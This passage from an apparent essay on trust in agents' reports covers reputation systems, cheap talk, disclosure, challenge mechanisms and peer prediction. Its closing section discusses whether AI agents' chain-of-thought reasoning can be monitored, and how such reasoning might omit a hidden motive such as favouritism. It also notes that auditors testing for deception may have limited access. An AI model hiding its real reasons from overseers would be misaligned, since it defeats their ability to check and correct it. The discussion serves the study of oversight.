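The ratings are close, although the second hospital's reports are worthless. The institution needs separate records for compatible and incompatible matches, and its record for incompatible matches has only ten cases, three of them with false reports. Using the middle 95 per cent of the beta distribution, the underlying rate of false reports could be anywhere from about 11 to 61 per cent. One report would be enough for surgery if that rate were below about 18 per cent, so the institution can't be sure from this record that it needs a second report.

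It could find out faster by sending the hospital some samples it already knows are incompatible. Fifty of these would provide as many incompatible cases as 500 ordinary matches. Bovens and Hartmann treat a similar procedure, calibrating an instrument against a more reliable one, as one of the main ways to learn from imperfect instruments. The hospital must not be able to recognise the test samples, or it may handle them more carefully than the rest.

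### Second-hand trust

An institution that has never dealt with a hospital might ask a regional health agency about it. How much the agency's opinion should count depends on how good the agency's advice is. Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a method from subjective logic, a kind of probability theory that keeps track of ignorance. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. They calculate it from a record as follows:

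`b = r / (r + s + 2)`, `d = s / (r + s + 2)`, `u = 2 / (r + s + 2)`

Suppose the agency has given the institution seven good pieces of advice and one bad one, so the institution's opinion of its advice is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The agency has seen 16 correct reports and two wrong ones from the hospital, so its opinion of the hospital is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The institution discounts the agency's opinion by multiplying both its belief and its disbelief by 0.7, and counts the rest as uncertainty.

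| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's opinion of the hospital | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Institution's opinion after discounting | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

Converted back into feedback, the agency's 18 cases count as about 3.4 cases that the institution had checked itself, and the hospital's rating falls from 0.85 to about 0.75. Each additional intermediary weakens the opinion further.

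Doubts about the agency make the institution less certain about the hospital, but they don't make it think worse of the hospital. This is sensible, since praise from a careless adviser isn't evidence of bad work. But the method can't make use of an adviser who is reliably wrong, even though that adviser's praise would be evidence against the hospital.

Jøsang and Ismail combine the opinions of several advisers by adding up their feedback, and assume nobody counts the same feedback twice. Two agencies that rely on the same 18 cases would break that assumption. In their proposed market, an agent's reputation as a trader also determines how much its ratings of others count. An institution would do better to keep an agent's reputation for its own work separate from its reputation as a rater, because a hospital that tests blood well may be a poor judge of other hospitals, especially its competitors.

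### What a reputation leaves out

Reports that nobody checks add nothing to a reputation, because the beta formula counts them in neither r nor s. A hospital with seven correct reports, one wrong one and a thousand unchecked ones still has a rating of 0.8, and a hospital with only the thousand unchecked reports has 0.5, the same as a newcomer. An institution that treated the absence of complaints as good feedback would give the second hospital 0.999. An institution that accepts reports until someone challenges them could easily make this mistake, because a report that nobody was able to challenge looks the same in the log as one that someone checked without finding an error.

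*The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) offers a partial exception. It studies how people revise their trust in a source when they never learn the truth. It uses Bovens and Hartmann's model, with an unreliable source whose reports are no more informative than a coin flip. Suppose a claim has a 0.3 probability of being true and each source has a 0.5 probability of being reliable.

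| Independent sources that report the claim | Probability that the claim is true | Probability that the first source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Two | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Three | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The first report of an unlikely claim makes the claim more credible but lowers trust in its source. When other sources confirm the claim, trust in the first source recovers and then rises above its starting level. Participants in the experiment revised their trust in this U-shaped pattern, and lowered it again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as training at the same poor school.

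An institution can use agreement between independent sources as a kind of check when it has nothing better. When there is only one source, the institution compares the report with what it already believed. A hospital then earns trust by reporting what the institution expects and loses it by reporting something unexpected, even when the report is true.

A good record on checkable claims may also be a poor guide to uncheckable ones. Madsen and colleagues distinguish expertise, the ability to give accurate information, from trustworthiness, the intention to give it. They note that expertise depends on the subject, so a carpenter who knows wood may be no help with neurosurgery. A hospital that has reported 500 blood groups correctly might have an excellent laboratory and still misjudge how urgently a patient needs a heart transplant.

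Its intentions may differ too. The hospital knows that someone can retest a blood group, and that hardly anyone can test a doctor's judgement of urgency. The Danish tax audits found far more evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, so an authority that had inferred people's general honesty from their declared wages would have been badly wrong. (How a source with a stake in the answer chooses what to report is a problem of its own.)

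Keeping a separate record for each kind of claim avoids some of these errors but leaves fewer cases in each record. If checking every claim of one kind is too expensive, the institution can check a random sample and build a record from that. It can't do this for claims that nobody can ever check, such as claims about what the hospital's staff believed, and a good record on other kinds of claim is at most a weak reason for trust.

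### Starting again under a new name

Jøsang and Ismail assume that agents can't change their identity, and leave it to others to ensure this. If agents can change identity, one with one good report and seven bad ones can raise its rating under their formula from 0.2 to 0.5 by returning under another name.

The institution could start newcomers at a lower rating, such as 0.2, by replacing the 2 in the formula with a 5. This agent would then gain almost nothing from a new name, but an honest newcomer would need 15 correct reports to reach a rating of 0.8, instead of three.

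Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In each round of their model, a large group of players meet in random pairs, and each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves, and newcomers replace them.

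If players can't change names, they can all cooperate and defect only against those who misbehaved in the previous round. This stops working if they can change names for free, because a player can defect and take a new name, and others will cooperate with them again. The players could try to deter this by threatening to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but in a large group someone will soon defect by mistake and end cooperation for everyone.

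What works better is to make newcomers "pay their dues". They have to cooperate with established players who sometimes defect against them. A new name then costs more than a defection gains. The average payoff falls from 1 to about

`1 − α / (2 − α)`

With α = 0.1, which means players stay ten rounds on average, the loss is about 5 per cent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better when the group is large and mistakes are rare but do occur. Honest newcomers have to put up with distrust because nobody can tell them apart from returning offenders.

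They also describe how this distrust affected an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. After someone calling herself Kim deceived the group for months, its members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents. The suspicion put off some newcomers, and many existing members stopped posting.

An entry fee would make dues explicit, but Friedman and Resnick note that even the best overall fee will often exclude poorer participants without deterring the richest. They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary issues each person at most one identifier for a given setting, using an encryption method that keeps the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. Participants can then refuse to trust anyone who lacks one.

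Hospitals can't easily change their names, because a regulator licenses them. The owner of a software agent can register a new agent in seconds, so an institution should attach an agent's reputation to its owner, or to a licence or deposit that is hard to replace.

Comparing sources is also less reliable when agents can easily create new identities. An agent with two identities can confirm its own report, and the institution would then wrongly raise the probability of a compatible match from 0.967 to 0.990. According to Jøsang and Ismail, two of the three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 dollars had good ratings, built up by praising each other and making some honest sales. The ratings gave no sign of the fraud, but the buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

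### Whether to trust strangers by default

An institution has to give some weight to reports from a newcomer with no record. Philosophers have argued for centuries about the corresponding question of whether a person needs independent reasons to believe a stranger. Most agree that people learn a great deal from what others tell them. Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony* that philosophers disagree mainly about how and when they do so.

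Hume, in *Of Miracles*, held that people believe witnesses only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. He proposed weighing the cases on each side and deducting the smaller number from the greater. A hundred against fifty leaves the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one gives fairly strong assurance. The beta system follows him closely. Jøsang and Ismail also express their rating on a scale from −1 to 1, as

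`(r − s) / (r + s + 2)`

which gives 0.33 for Hume's first case and 0.96 for his second. Hume thought that testimony deserves less trust when witnesses are few, contradict each other or have an interest in what they affirm, and that more unusual facts need stronger testimony. In the terms used here, the unusual fact has a low prior probability, and the witness's interest lowers the likelihood ratio.

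The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls views like Hume's reductionist, because they reduce trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. Elizabeth Fricker defends a local version, in which a hearer needs reasons that don't rest on testimony to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Without this requirement, she argues, a reader could be justified in believing an anonymous blogger merely because nothing counted against the blog.

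Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, and more recently C. A. J. Coady defended trust by default, the view that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. Reid thought that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that they have some sense of when not to believe them. Coady objected to the broader reductionist claim that people trust testimony because they have found it reliable in general. Almost everyone has checked at most a tiny part of what they have heard, and did much of that checking by asking someone else.

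The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that local reductionism has its own difficulties. Young children seem justified in believing their parents, though they have had no chance to test their parents' reliability. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions in a foreign city also seems justified in believing the answer. Some psychological research also suggests that people are bad at telling when a statement is false, which would leave them with few good reasons to trust anyone in particular.

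Most of these arguments for default trust are weaker when the hearer is an institution. Unlike a child, an institution can keep records, demand licences and decide how to treat newcomers before the first one arrives. Reid's natural honesty, if it exists, is a trait of people, whereas a program has whatever dispositions its builder gave it. The traveller can act on a modest probability because a mistake means only a short walk in the wrong direction, but even if the institution were justified in *believing* the hospital at 0.967, it would not be justified in starting surgery.

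In the philosophical examples, the stranger in the street was there before the traveller arrived and has nothing to gain from misleading anyone. An institution, however, applies the same published rule to everyone, and a rule of trusting strangers by default gives dishonest agents a reason to join. If new identities are easy to create, they can return as strangers each time. The default may therefore lower the share of honest newcomers on which it relies.

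Coady's objection does apply to institutions, however. An institution that "checks" a hospital's report usually compares it with a laboratory's report, and it trusts the laboratory because of an inspector's report. Even the hospital's record of seven correct reports and one wrong one depends on somebody's word about which were correct. An institution can choose sources that have different interests and no contact with each other, but it still has to rely on testimony, so it has to trust some sources more than their checked record supports.

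For newcomers, Fricker's requirement is the better starting point, and it need not be very demanding. One defence of local reductionism allows a hearer who knows little about a speaker to rely on the context instead. For an institution, that context could include the newcomer's licence, the record of similar newcomers and what this one would lose if caught making a false report. Such evidence can justify a likelihood ratio above 1 for a first report, which may be enough to put a patient on a list of candidates.

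## Reports from agents with a stake in the answer

The hospital's likelihood ratio of 3.27 came from its error rates, which may change once the hospital cares what the institution does with its report. Suppose one patient in five needs a transplant urgently, and a hospital has so far described 90 per cent of its urgent patients and 10 per cent of the others as urgent. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a report of urgency raises the probability that the patient is urgent from 0.2 to 0.69.

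The institution then announces that it will move a patient up the waiting list whenever this probability is above 0.5. The hospital can now help any patient by describing them as urgent. If it does this for all of them, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, the probability stays at 0.2, and the institution stops moving anyone up. The urgent patients lose the most, because the hospital's reports no longer distinguish them from the others.

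A longer record would not have prevented this, because the old reports, though informative, described how the hospital behaved when little depended on its answers. Reading the messages differently would not solve the problem either, because a hospital that wants every patient moved up will send whichever message has that effect. An unchecked report can be informative only if the sender and the receiver want partly the same thing.

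### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed how much a better-informed sender can communicate in this way to a receiver who then makes a decision that affects both. They found that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in.

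In the standard example, a number t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the sender knows it. Suppose the sender is a hospital, t is a patient's urgency, and the institution chooses a priority y. The institution wants y to equal t, while the hospital wants y to equal t + b, where b is the hospital's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between y and the value it wanted.

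Suppose b is 1/20 and a patient's urgency is 0.40, so the hospital wants a priority of 0.45. If the institution took reports at face value, the hospital would report 0.45. If the institution subtracted 0.05 from every report, the hospital would report 0.50, and larger deductions would lead to higher reports. The institution therefore can't rely on exact numbers, but it can rely on reports that use three rough categories.

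| Message | Patients it covers | Priority the institution sets |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Urgency from 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | Urgency from 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | Urgency from 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

For the patient at 0.40, reporting "middle" leads to a priority 0.15 below what the hospital wants, and reporting "high" leads to one 0.28 above it. The hospital would like to exaggerate a little, but "high" exaggerates too much, so it truthfully reports "middle".

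The cut points follow from the requirement that a hospital whose patient is exactly at a cut point must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Its preferred priority then lies halfway between the two priorities on offer, which is possible only if each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the first of three intervals has length x, the lengths add up to

`x + (x + 4b) + (x + 8b) = 1`

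With b = 1/20, x is 0.133, so the cut points are 0.133 and 0.467. With four intervals the equation would be 4x + 24b = 1, which makes x negative, so three is the maximum. With b = 1/4, even with only two intervals, the first would have zero length.

| Bias b | Most messages that can carry different information | Typical error in the priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 |
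| 1/10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. An institution that received no reports and gave every patient a priority of 0.5 would have an error of 0.29.)

A hospital with a bias of 1/20 would therefore convey at most three levels of urgency, even on a scale from 0 to 100. These figures are maximums. At any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the institution ignores all reports, so the hospital has no reason to make them informative.

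The hospital suffers from this too. With three messages its average loss is about 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if the hospital could commit to telling the truth. The institution might have a less biased doctor assess the patient, or it might let the hospital set the priority itself. In the second case the hospital would always choose t + 0.05, so the error would be 0.05 instead of 0.13. But the institution would have to promise never to correct the hospital's choice, and be confident that the bias was that small.

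### Evidence that agents can withhold but not fake

Most theoretical work on direct communication takes one of two approaches, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. The first is cheap talk, in which agents can lie without penalty. The second, which goes back to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, assumes that agents can prove what they claim, so they can withhold information but can't lie. An institution that audits reports and fines false ones falls between the two, because agents can lie but risk a fine.

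Suppose a seller in the water market has a certified measurement of how much water a right yields. Every amount from 0 to 100 units is equally likely, and buyers pay one euro for each unit they expect to get. The seller may show the certificate or withhold it.

If buyers paid the average price of 50 to sellers who showed nothing, every seller with more than 50 units would show the certificate. The silent sellers would then have 25 units on average. Once buyers realised this, they would pay only 25, and sellers with between 25 and 50 units would show their certificates too. Buyers would then pay silent sellers 12.5, then 6.25, and so on until only sellers with almost no water had nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers end up with all the information, although no rule requires disclosure, because they assume the worst about any seller who stays silent.

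Buyers can treat vague statements with the same suspicion. A seller who proves only that the right yields "at least 30 units" should expect buyers to assume that it yields exactly 30, since a seller with 40 would have proved 40.

Unravelling stops early if some sellers have no certificate, because buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller lacks one or is hiding a bad one. Buyers pay every silent seller the average value for that group, so a seller whose certificate shows a lower value withholds it.

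| Sellers who have a measurement | Who withholds it | Price for a silent seller |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nobody with more than 0 units | 0 |
| 99% | Those with less than 9 units | 9 |
| 90% | Those with less than 24 units | 24 |
| 50% | Those with less than 41 units | 41 |

Even if only one seller in a hundred lacks a measurement, sellers with up to 9 units can pretend to lack one too. This hurts the sellers who really have no measurement, because they get 9 for water worth 50 on average.

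Disclosure costs have a similar effect. If everyone has a measurement but showing it costs 10, a seller with 20 units gets 10 whether or not they show it, and sellers with fewer than 20 stay silent. The argument also requires that all sellers want buyers to believe the same thing. A hospital might want a patient to look sicker when it applies for a heart and healthier when it applies for surgery, and a reader who doesn't know which it is applying for can't tell which result it would want to hide. Finally, the reader has to infer from silence that the news is bad. Buyers who kept paying 50 when sellers stayed silent would never learn about any right worth less.

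An institution can make it harder for agents to claim they have no evidence by requiring them all to have it. It may be unable to check a donor's blood group in time, but it can check from the laboratory's records that the hospital tests every donor. A hospital that withholds a result then can't plausibly claim that it has none. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's contract rules also count a missing certificate against the agent who should have supplied it, which is unfair to a buyer whose bank is slow to issue one.

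### When only some lies are possible

Some cases fall between cheap talk and full proof because the agent can tell some lies but not others. If the institution's courier collects a heart at 13:10, the hospital can report that the surgeons extracted it earlier than they did, but it can't report an extraction time of 14:00. In 1986 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont described such situations by listing, for each true state, the reports an agent can make in that state. They called this partially verifiable information.

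According to the revelation principle, anything an institution can achieve with rules under which agents lie, it can also achieve with rules under which they tell the truth. Designers usually take this principle for granted. It holds if agents can send any message, but Green and Laffont showed that it can fail if they can't.

Suppose a patient's condition is mild, moderate or severe, and the medical records are detailed enough that a doctor can exaggerate by one grade but not by two. Every doctor wants priority for their patient, and the institution wants to give it to moderate and severe cases. If it gives priority to everyone reported as at least moderate, doctors will report mild cases as moderate, and every patient will get priority. The institution can instead give priority only to patients reported as severe.

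| True condition | Reports the doctor can make | What the doctor reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild, moderate | Either | No priority |
| Moderate | Moderate, severe | Severe | Priority |
| Severe | Severe | Severe | Priority |

Every patient now gets what the institution intended, but only because doctors report moderate cases as severe. No rule under which doctors tell the truth could achieve this, because if an honest report of "moderate" earned priority, doctors could get it for mild cases by reporting them as moderate. The problem disappears when any agent who can pass for a second type can also pass for everything that type can pass for. That condition fails here because a mild case can pass for moderate and a moderate one for severe, but a mild one can't pass for severe.

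Institutions probably do something like this whenever they set a high threshold because they expect everyone to exaggerate. This is unfair to patients whose doctors refuse to lie, since a moderate case reported honestly gets nothing. More detailed records would be better if they made it impossible to pass off a mild case as moderate, because the institution could then prioritize honest reports of moderate cases.

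### Facts that both parties know and no court can establish

Sometimes two agents with opposed interests both know a fact that the institution can't find out. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable, because the agents know it but a court couldn't establish it. For example, the buyer and seller of some water may both know how clean it is, but a court can't test it after the buyer has used it. A contract that pays more for clean water then seems unenforceable, and a seller who foresees this won't spend money on cleaning the water.

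Moore and Repullo (1988) proved that an institution can still make outcomes depend on such facts by using a procedure that lets one party challenge the other's report. The procedure needs at most three stages and can implement almost any rule the parties might want, under conditions that usually hold if there is at least one private good. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain it with an example from Hart and Moore, in which a good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer and the contract should make the buyer pay its true value.

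1. The buyer announces the value. If the buyer says "high", the price is 14 and the procedure ends.
2. If the buyer says "low", the seller can accept this, and the price is 10.
3. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer takes this offer, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller has to pay 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

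| After a challenge | Good worth 14 | Good worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain from taking the offer | 14 − 6 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Buyer's gain from the coin toss | 14 / 2 = 7 | 10 / 2 = 5 |
| What the buyer does | Takes the offer | Refuses |
| What the seller gets by challenging | 6 + 9 = 15 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| What the seller gets by not challenging | 10 | 10 |

The offer of 6 tests the buyer's report, because a buyer prefers it to the coin toss only if the good is worth more than 12. The seller therefore challenges a false "low" and leaves a true one alone. A buyer who lies about a good worth 14 ends up with 8 − 9 = −1, compared with 0 for telling the truth. If everyone reasons correctly, the buyer tells the truth, the seller never challenges, and nobody pays a fine. The institution only has to read messages and collect money.

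Maskin and Tirole used a three-stage procedure of this kind in 1999 to argue that parties don't need verifiable facts to write good contracts. This challenged Grossman and Hart's theory that people own assets partly to protect themselves when contracts can't cover what matters.

### How slight uncertainty breaks the procedure

Aghion and colleagues show that the procedure depends on both parties knowing the value for certain. They model a case in which each party receives a signal that is almost always right, but the buyer's is much more accurate. When the model's error parameter is 1 per cent, both signals are right about 99 per cent of the time.

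Suppose the buyer always reports honestly. A seller whose signal was high hears the buyer say "low". One of the signals must be wrong, and it is probably the seller's. If the two values were initially equally likely, the seller should be about 99.5 per cent sure that the good is worth only 10, so the seller doesn't challenge. But a buyer who expects this can say "low" about a good worth 14 and save 4. Honest reporting therefore can't be an equilibrium in pure strategies. Aghion and colleagues prove that even if the parties randomise, their behaviour doesn't approach honesty as the errors shrink towards zero.

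The threat of a challenge deters the buyer from lying only if the seller trusts their own observation over the buyer's report. But an honest buyer's report is better evidence than the seller's observation, and a seller who believes the buyer is less likely to challenge a false report, which makes lying safer.

With a different pattern of errors, there is also an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges, so the buyer pays 10 even for a good worth 14. The seller keeps quiet because the buyer would take a challenge as a sign that the seller had seen a low signal, and would refuse the offer of 6. The seller would then have to pay the fine.

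Their more general theorem covers every procedure with finitely many stages and moves, for rules that lack a property called Maskin monotonicity. A rule has this property if an outcome that is right in one situation remains right in any other where nobody likes that outcome less compared with the alternatives. The rule that the buyer pays the good's true value lacks it. A sale at 10 is right when the good is worth 10. When the good is worth 14, the buyer likes that sale even more and the seller likes it just as much, but the right price is now 14. For any rule that lacks the property, some arbitrarily small uncertainty creates an equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

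*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) objects that Aghion and colleagues allow too many kinds of uncertainty, because people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does. Excluding cases where they don't is reasonable and may rescue other procedures, but not this one, because the buyer in the first example already knows the good's value better than the seller does.

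### Retaliation in the laboratory

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments in which the procedure failed to produce the truth in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew the value exactly. Many of the lies came from participants with pessimistic beliefs. Slight uncertainty about the value made lying more frequent and more persistent.

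Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, identified another cause: large fines make people retaliate against legitimate challenges. The article's *Online Appendix* gives the payments. Buyers announced a value between 100 and 300, and the price rose with the announcement. Rejecting a challenge cancelled the sale, and the fines were 250 for each side. Suppose the good is worth 260. An honest buyer pays 190 and gains 70, while a buyer who says 240 pays only 175 if the seller doesn't challenge.

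| After the buyer says 240 | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The seller accepts | 85 | 175 |
| The seller challenges, and the buyer takes the new offer of 245 | −235 | 495 |
| The seller challenges, and the buyer refuses the offer | −250 | −250 |

A challenged buyer who refuses gives up 15 and costs the seller 745. A buyer will therefore refuse if they are willing to spend just over two cents to take a dollar away from the seller. Fehr and colleagues report that buyers retaliated against justified challenges with very high probability. Given the payments above, a seller who expects retaliation more than 43 per cent of the time earns more by accepting the lie. Buyers regularly told small lies, and sellers challenged them only about 20 per cent of the time.

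Even so, lying may not have been profitable. If sellers challenged a lie of 20 at that average rate, a buyer would gain about 20 on average by telling it, compared with 70 by being honest. Buyers may have underestimated the risk. The theory promised honest reports and no disputes, but some buyers lied, and some pairs ended up with a cancelled sale and two fines.

Fehr and colleagues redesigned the procedure to make use of the seller's resentment. Both parties announce the value at the same time, and if they disagree, the seller pays the fine at once and then decides whether to challenge. Because the seller has already lost the 250, a challenge puts less at risk. With the same fines, challenging would be profitable as long as the chance of retaliation was below about 65 per cent, instead of 43. A seller who resents paying for the buyer's lie may challenge even when it isn't profitable.

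The new procedure achieved high rates of truth-telling in the experiment. In theory it makes honesty an equilibrium for a wider range of temperaments, but for some it also adds an equilibrium in which both parties announce the same false value. A program that only maximised its profit would not retaliate, so the original procedure might suit software agents better than people, although uncertainty about the facts would still be a problem.

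### Paying for agreement

The challenge procedure needs two parties with opposing interests. When the agents who know a fact have no such conflict, an institution can instead pay each of them according to how its report compares with the others'. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed this method, called peer prediction, in 2005. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested a later version by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that includes the original as a special case.

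In their story, some children visit a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be type A, where 20 per cent of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, or type B, where 70 per cent are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet drawn at random. A clown then asks each child which kind they got and pays them based on their answer and one other child's.

| | The other child says M&M's | The other child says gummy bears |
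|---|---|---|
| **Child says M&M's** | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| **Child says gummy bears** | $0.30 | $1.20 |

The payments work because each child's sweet is evidence about the others'. A child who got M&M's is probably at a type B house, so the chance that another child also got M&M's is 59 per cent. If a child got gummy bears, the chance that another child got M&M's is only 34 per cent.

| | Average pay for saying M&M's | Average pay for saying gummy bears |
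|---|---|---|
| **Child got M&M's** | $0.92 | $0.67 |
| **Child got gummy bears** | $0.57 | $0.90 |

If the other child tells the truth, as these averages assume, each child earns most by telling the truth too, and the clown never has to look at a sweet. An institution could pay laboratories in the same way for reports on samples from the same donor. Both the institution and the laboratories would first have to know how often laboratories get each result. Waggoner and Chen point out in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that existing methods all need assumptions of this sort, either about what the institution knows or about how the participants' information is related.

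The children can also earn more by ignoring their sweets. If everyone always says "M&M's", each gets $1.50, compared with an average of $0.91 when everyone is honest. This is also an equilibrium, because no child gains by being the only one to answer differently. The clown learns nothing from it. Gao and colleagues explain that such equilibria are unavoidable in general because the mechanism compares the reports only with one another. If each payment depends on a single other report, at least one of the two equilibria in which everyone always gives the same answer pays more than honesty.

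The designer can make simple agreement less attractive by rewarding a participant for agreeing with most, but not all, of the others. This requires at least four participants, each paid according to all the others' reports. Gao and colleagues tested two payment rules of this type and two of the simpler type on workers recruited through an online labour market. The workers played in fixed groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' past answers. Each worker's bonus was their average payment per round.

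| Payment rule | Pay if everyone gives the same fixed answer | Average pay if everyone is honest | Games that settled on an uninformative pattern | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other report, M&M's pays best | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | About 46% on "always M&M's" | About 5% |
| One other report, both answers pay equally | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% on "always gummy bears" | Under 4% |
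| All reports, full agreement unstable | $0.80 | $0.90 | Under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split | None |
| All reports, full agreement pays badly | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% on "always M&M's" | None |

Workers played just over 100 games under each rule. Under the first, the share of games in which everybody always said "M&M's" rose from 8 to about 46 per cent as the rounds went on, and the workers earned $1.13 a round, more than they would have earned by being honest. Under the second, the payments favoured neither answer, but gummy bears were slightly more common (55 per cent of sweets), and workers who noticed this told the researchers that they had deliberately coordinated on that answer. The last two rules broke up these simple agreements but didn't make the workers honest. Under the third, more than half the workers answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what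 the rule rewarded.

Gao and colleagues also paid 411 workers a flat $0.90 a round to play alone, regardless of what they reported. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with about 15 per cent of the group under the first payment rule. Honesty was the easiest option for workers on flat pay, and the researchers suggest that the payments prompted others to look for something more profitable.

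This is strong evidence against using peer prediction where honesty is easy anyway. It is weaker evidence about agents with a stake in the answer, because the workers had no reason to care what the clown believed. Gao and colleagues describe an experiment by Leslie John and others in which psychologists answered an anonymous survey about their own questionable research practices. Honesty was presumably uncomfortable there, and a related payment method called the Bayesian truth serum raised the share who admitted to such practices. The workers' fixed groups may also have made coordination easier than it would be among strangers, and Gao and colleagues propose repeating the test with new partners in each round.

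Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, also note that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium, and look for payments that would make it the obvious choice. Even with better payments, the institution would still have to pay enough to outweigh an outside interest. Under the first rule, honesty earns a child only $0.25 to $0.33 more than lying. To outweigh a gain of $100 from a false report, the institution would have to multiply all the payments by 300 to 400, and would then pay roughly $300 for each honest report.

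An institution could also compare some of the reports with one from a source it trusts. But under the first rule, agreeing with the other children pays so well that a child with gummy bears would abandon "always M&M's" only if the clown used the trusted source for at least 79 per cent of comparisons. An institution with a trusted source would usually do better to pay agents a flat fee, check a small random sample of their reports against that source, and fine them for false ones.

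## What AI agents say about their own reasoning and work

Under the black-box assumption, an institution has no evidence of how an agent reasons. But many AI agents built on language models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. If an institution could read and rely on this text, it might be able to check norms that it otherwise cannot, such as the ban on favouritism.

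### Reasoning, process and account

Suppose the allocator in the organ example is an agent of this kind. It writes "patient 12 is the most urgent, and the tissue test found no conflict", assigns the heart to patient 12, and then tells the institution that it ran the compatibility check. A long series of calculations inside the model produced the assignment. The written reasoning is different from those calculations, and the agent's later report is different from both.

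An agent's written reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents how the agent reached its decision, and its account of its work is accurate if it matches what the agent did. Either can be true without the other. For example, the agent may have run the check it reports but left its real reason for choosing patient 12 out of the written reasoning.

Researchers can test the faithfulness of a model's reasoning by asking it a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the result. An institution could try this on the allocator by adding a note that a senior surgeon favours patient 12.

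*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) cites Chen et al. (2025) and other studies as evidence that a model's written reasoning is an incomplete account of its reasoning process. The paper adds that faithfulness tests typically use simple questions. These tests also don't show whether a model needed to write out its reasoning to find the answer or just tended to.

An institution may not need an agent's reasoning text to be faithful, as long as the text reveals any misconduct, a property known as monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive measures of two aspects of this property, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning that leads to the answer. Neither measure would necessarily expose favouritism. A clear and complete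 medical argument for patient 12 could score well on both, even if the agent would have found an equally good argument for any patient it preferred.

### Levels of access

What anyone can see of a model depends largely on who runs it.

| Who is looking | What they can typically see |
|---|---|
| An institution dealing with an external agent | The agent's messages and its actions on the institution's platform |
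| The agent's owner, using another company's model | Also the agent's instructions and its use of tools, and sometimes its reasoning or a summary of it |
| The developer that runs the model | Also the full reasoning and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally |

Even specialist auditors may have limited access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of Astra, then OpenAI's most capable broadly released model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and could see its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo could not see the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

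An institution can't check the reasoning that an external agent's owner forwards to it, because the owner may have edited the text or had another model write it afterward. The developer of the agent's model could sign the text as the model produces it. The signature would show that the text is the model's unedited output, but not that it accurately describes how the model reached its decision.

### Why written reasoning can be informative

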